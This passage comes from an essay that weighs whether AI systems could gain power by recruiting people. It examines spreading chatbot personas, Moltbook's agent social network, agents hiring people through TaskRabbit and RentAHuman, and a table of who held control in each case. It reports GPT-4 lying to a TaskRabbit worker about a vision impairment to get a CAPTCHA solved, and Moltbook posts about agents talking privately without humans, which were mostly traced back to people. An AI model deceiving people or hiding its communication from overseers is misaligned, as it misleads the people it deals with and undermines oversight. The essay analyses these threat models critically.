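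This makes the cases less like a conspiracy of chatbots, but not harmless. Text that gets people to copy it can spread without a plan, and people who think a persona is alive may spend a lot of time on it. Still, copying a manifesto onto Reddit is very different from doing whatever the persona asks. Lopez's cases are good evidence that a chatbot can inspire devotion in some users, but much weaker evidence that anyone could direct that devotion toward a chosen goal.

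### Moltbook

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents were supposed to do all the posting while people watched. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the software behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents founded a religion or discussed ways to talk without humans listening.

People were behind many of these posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked into three widely shared screenshots about private communication between agents. Two were linked to accounts whose human owners were marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. The security company Wiz found that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, and that a flaw had let outsiders post as any of the agents.

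In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to separate the agents' own posts from those prompted by people. An OpenClaw agent left alone checks the site at regular intervals, so its posts should be evenly spaced. Prompts from a person make the spacing irregular. Li traced six viral stories to the accounts that started them, and none of the accounts was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing that suggested human involvement, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. Timing is indirect evidence, since an agent might post irregularly for technical reasons, but Li's result agrees with what Stewart and Wiz found by other means.

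Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents organise among themselves, but it is more useful as evidence about their owners. Thousands of people paid for computing time and gave software access to their machines so that it could chat with other software. They did this without having to be persuaded that the agents deserved it, apparently because they found it entertaining.

### Agents that hire people

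An AI with money may be able to hire people instead of persuading them, because many will do a small job for a stranger who pays. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an early example. During a safety test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The model came up with the lie itself, but researchers had set the task, supplied the money and helped it use the site.

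RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people for errands. The Wired reporter Reece Rogers signed up and earned nothing in two days. One agent messaged him about delivering flowers to Anthropic's office, a job that turned out to be publicity for a start-up, and kept messaging when he didn't reply. The site attracted many more people looking for work than agents with useful work to offer. This suggests that people willing to work for an AI are not scarce, at least for harmless errands.

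Andreessen's gift to Truth Terminal would have paid for 2,000 errands at $25 each. Workers might carry out one step of a harmful plan without recognising the plan, as the engineers do in Tegmark's tale. As of early December 2026, no publicly documented case appears to show an agent hiring people for a goal that its owner had not given it. To do so, an agent would first need money its owner didn't control, or an owner who didn't monitor its spending.

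### Who was in charge

The table compares the cases on four points.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who held the accounts and money | What people gave up | How easily they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | The model wrote about its goals; Ayrey trained it and chose what to post | Ayrey, then a foundation with human custodians | About $50,000 from one rich man; mostly cheap tokens from others | Traders could sell; Ayrey could shut it down |
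| Keeping GPT-4o | Users | OpenAI ran the model; users had their own accounts | Time, and for some a subscription | Easily in practice, painfully for attached users |
| Spreading personas | Often unclear | Users, and the companies whose models they used | Time, sometimes a great deal | By closing the chat, if they wanted to |
| Moltbook | Owners, to varying degrees | Owners and the site | Computing costs and some security | By switching the agent off |
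| Hired errands | Researchers or owners | Researchers or owners | A little time, usually for pay | By refusing the job |

In each case, a person or company could have cut off the AI's accounts, money or computers. The people who helped could also stop without being punished. A dictator's followers often can't, because the police or other followers will come after them. None of these AIs had a similar way to punish people who left, so none had the kind of control over people that the power argument depends on.

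Emotional attachment may keep people acting on an AI's behalf for longer than financial interest does. A trader who loses interest in the memecoin GOAT can sell it, but a user who thinks of GPT-4o as a friend may keep defending it for months without pay, even after OpenAI has switched it off. That loyalty would be much more useful to an AI seeking power than memecoin holdings. But loyalty to GPT-4o required very little of these users, and many might have felt differently if following its instructions had meant quitting their jobs or breaking the law.
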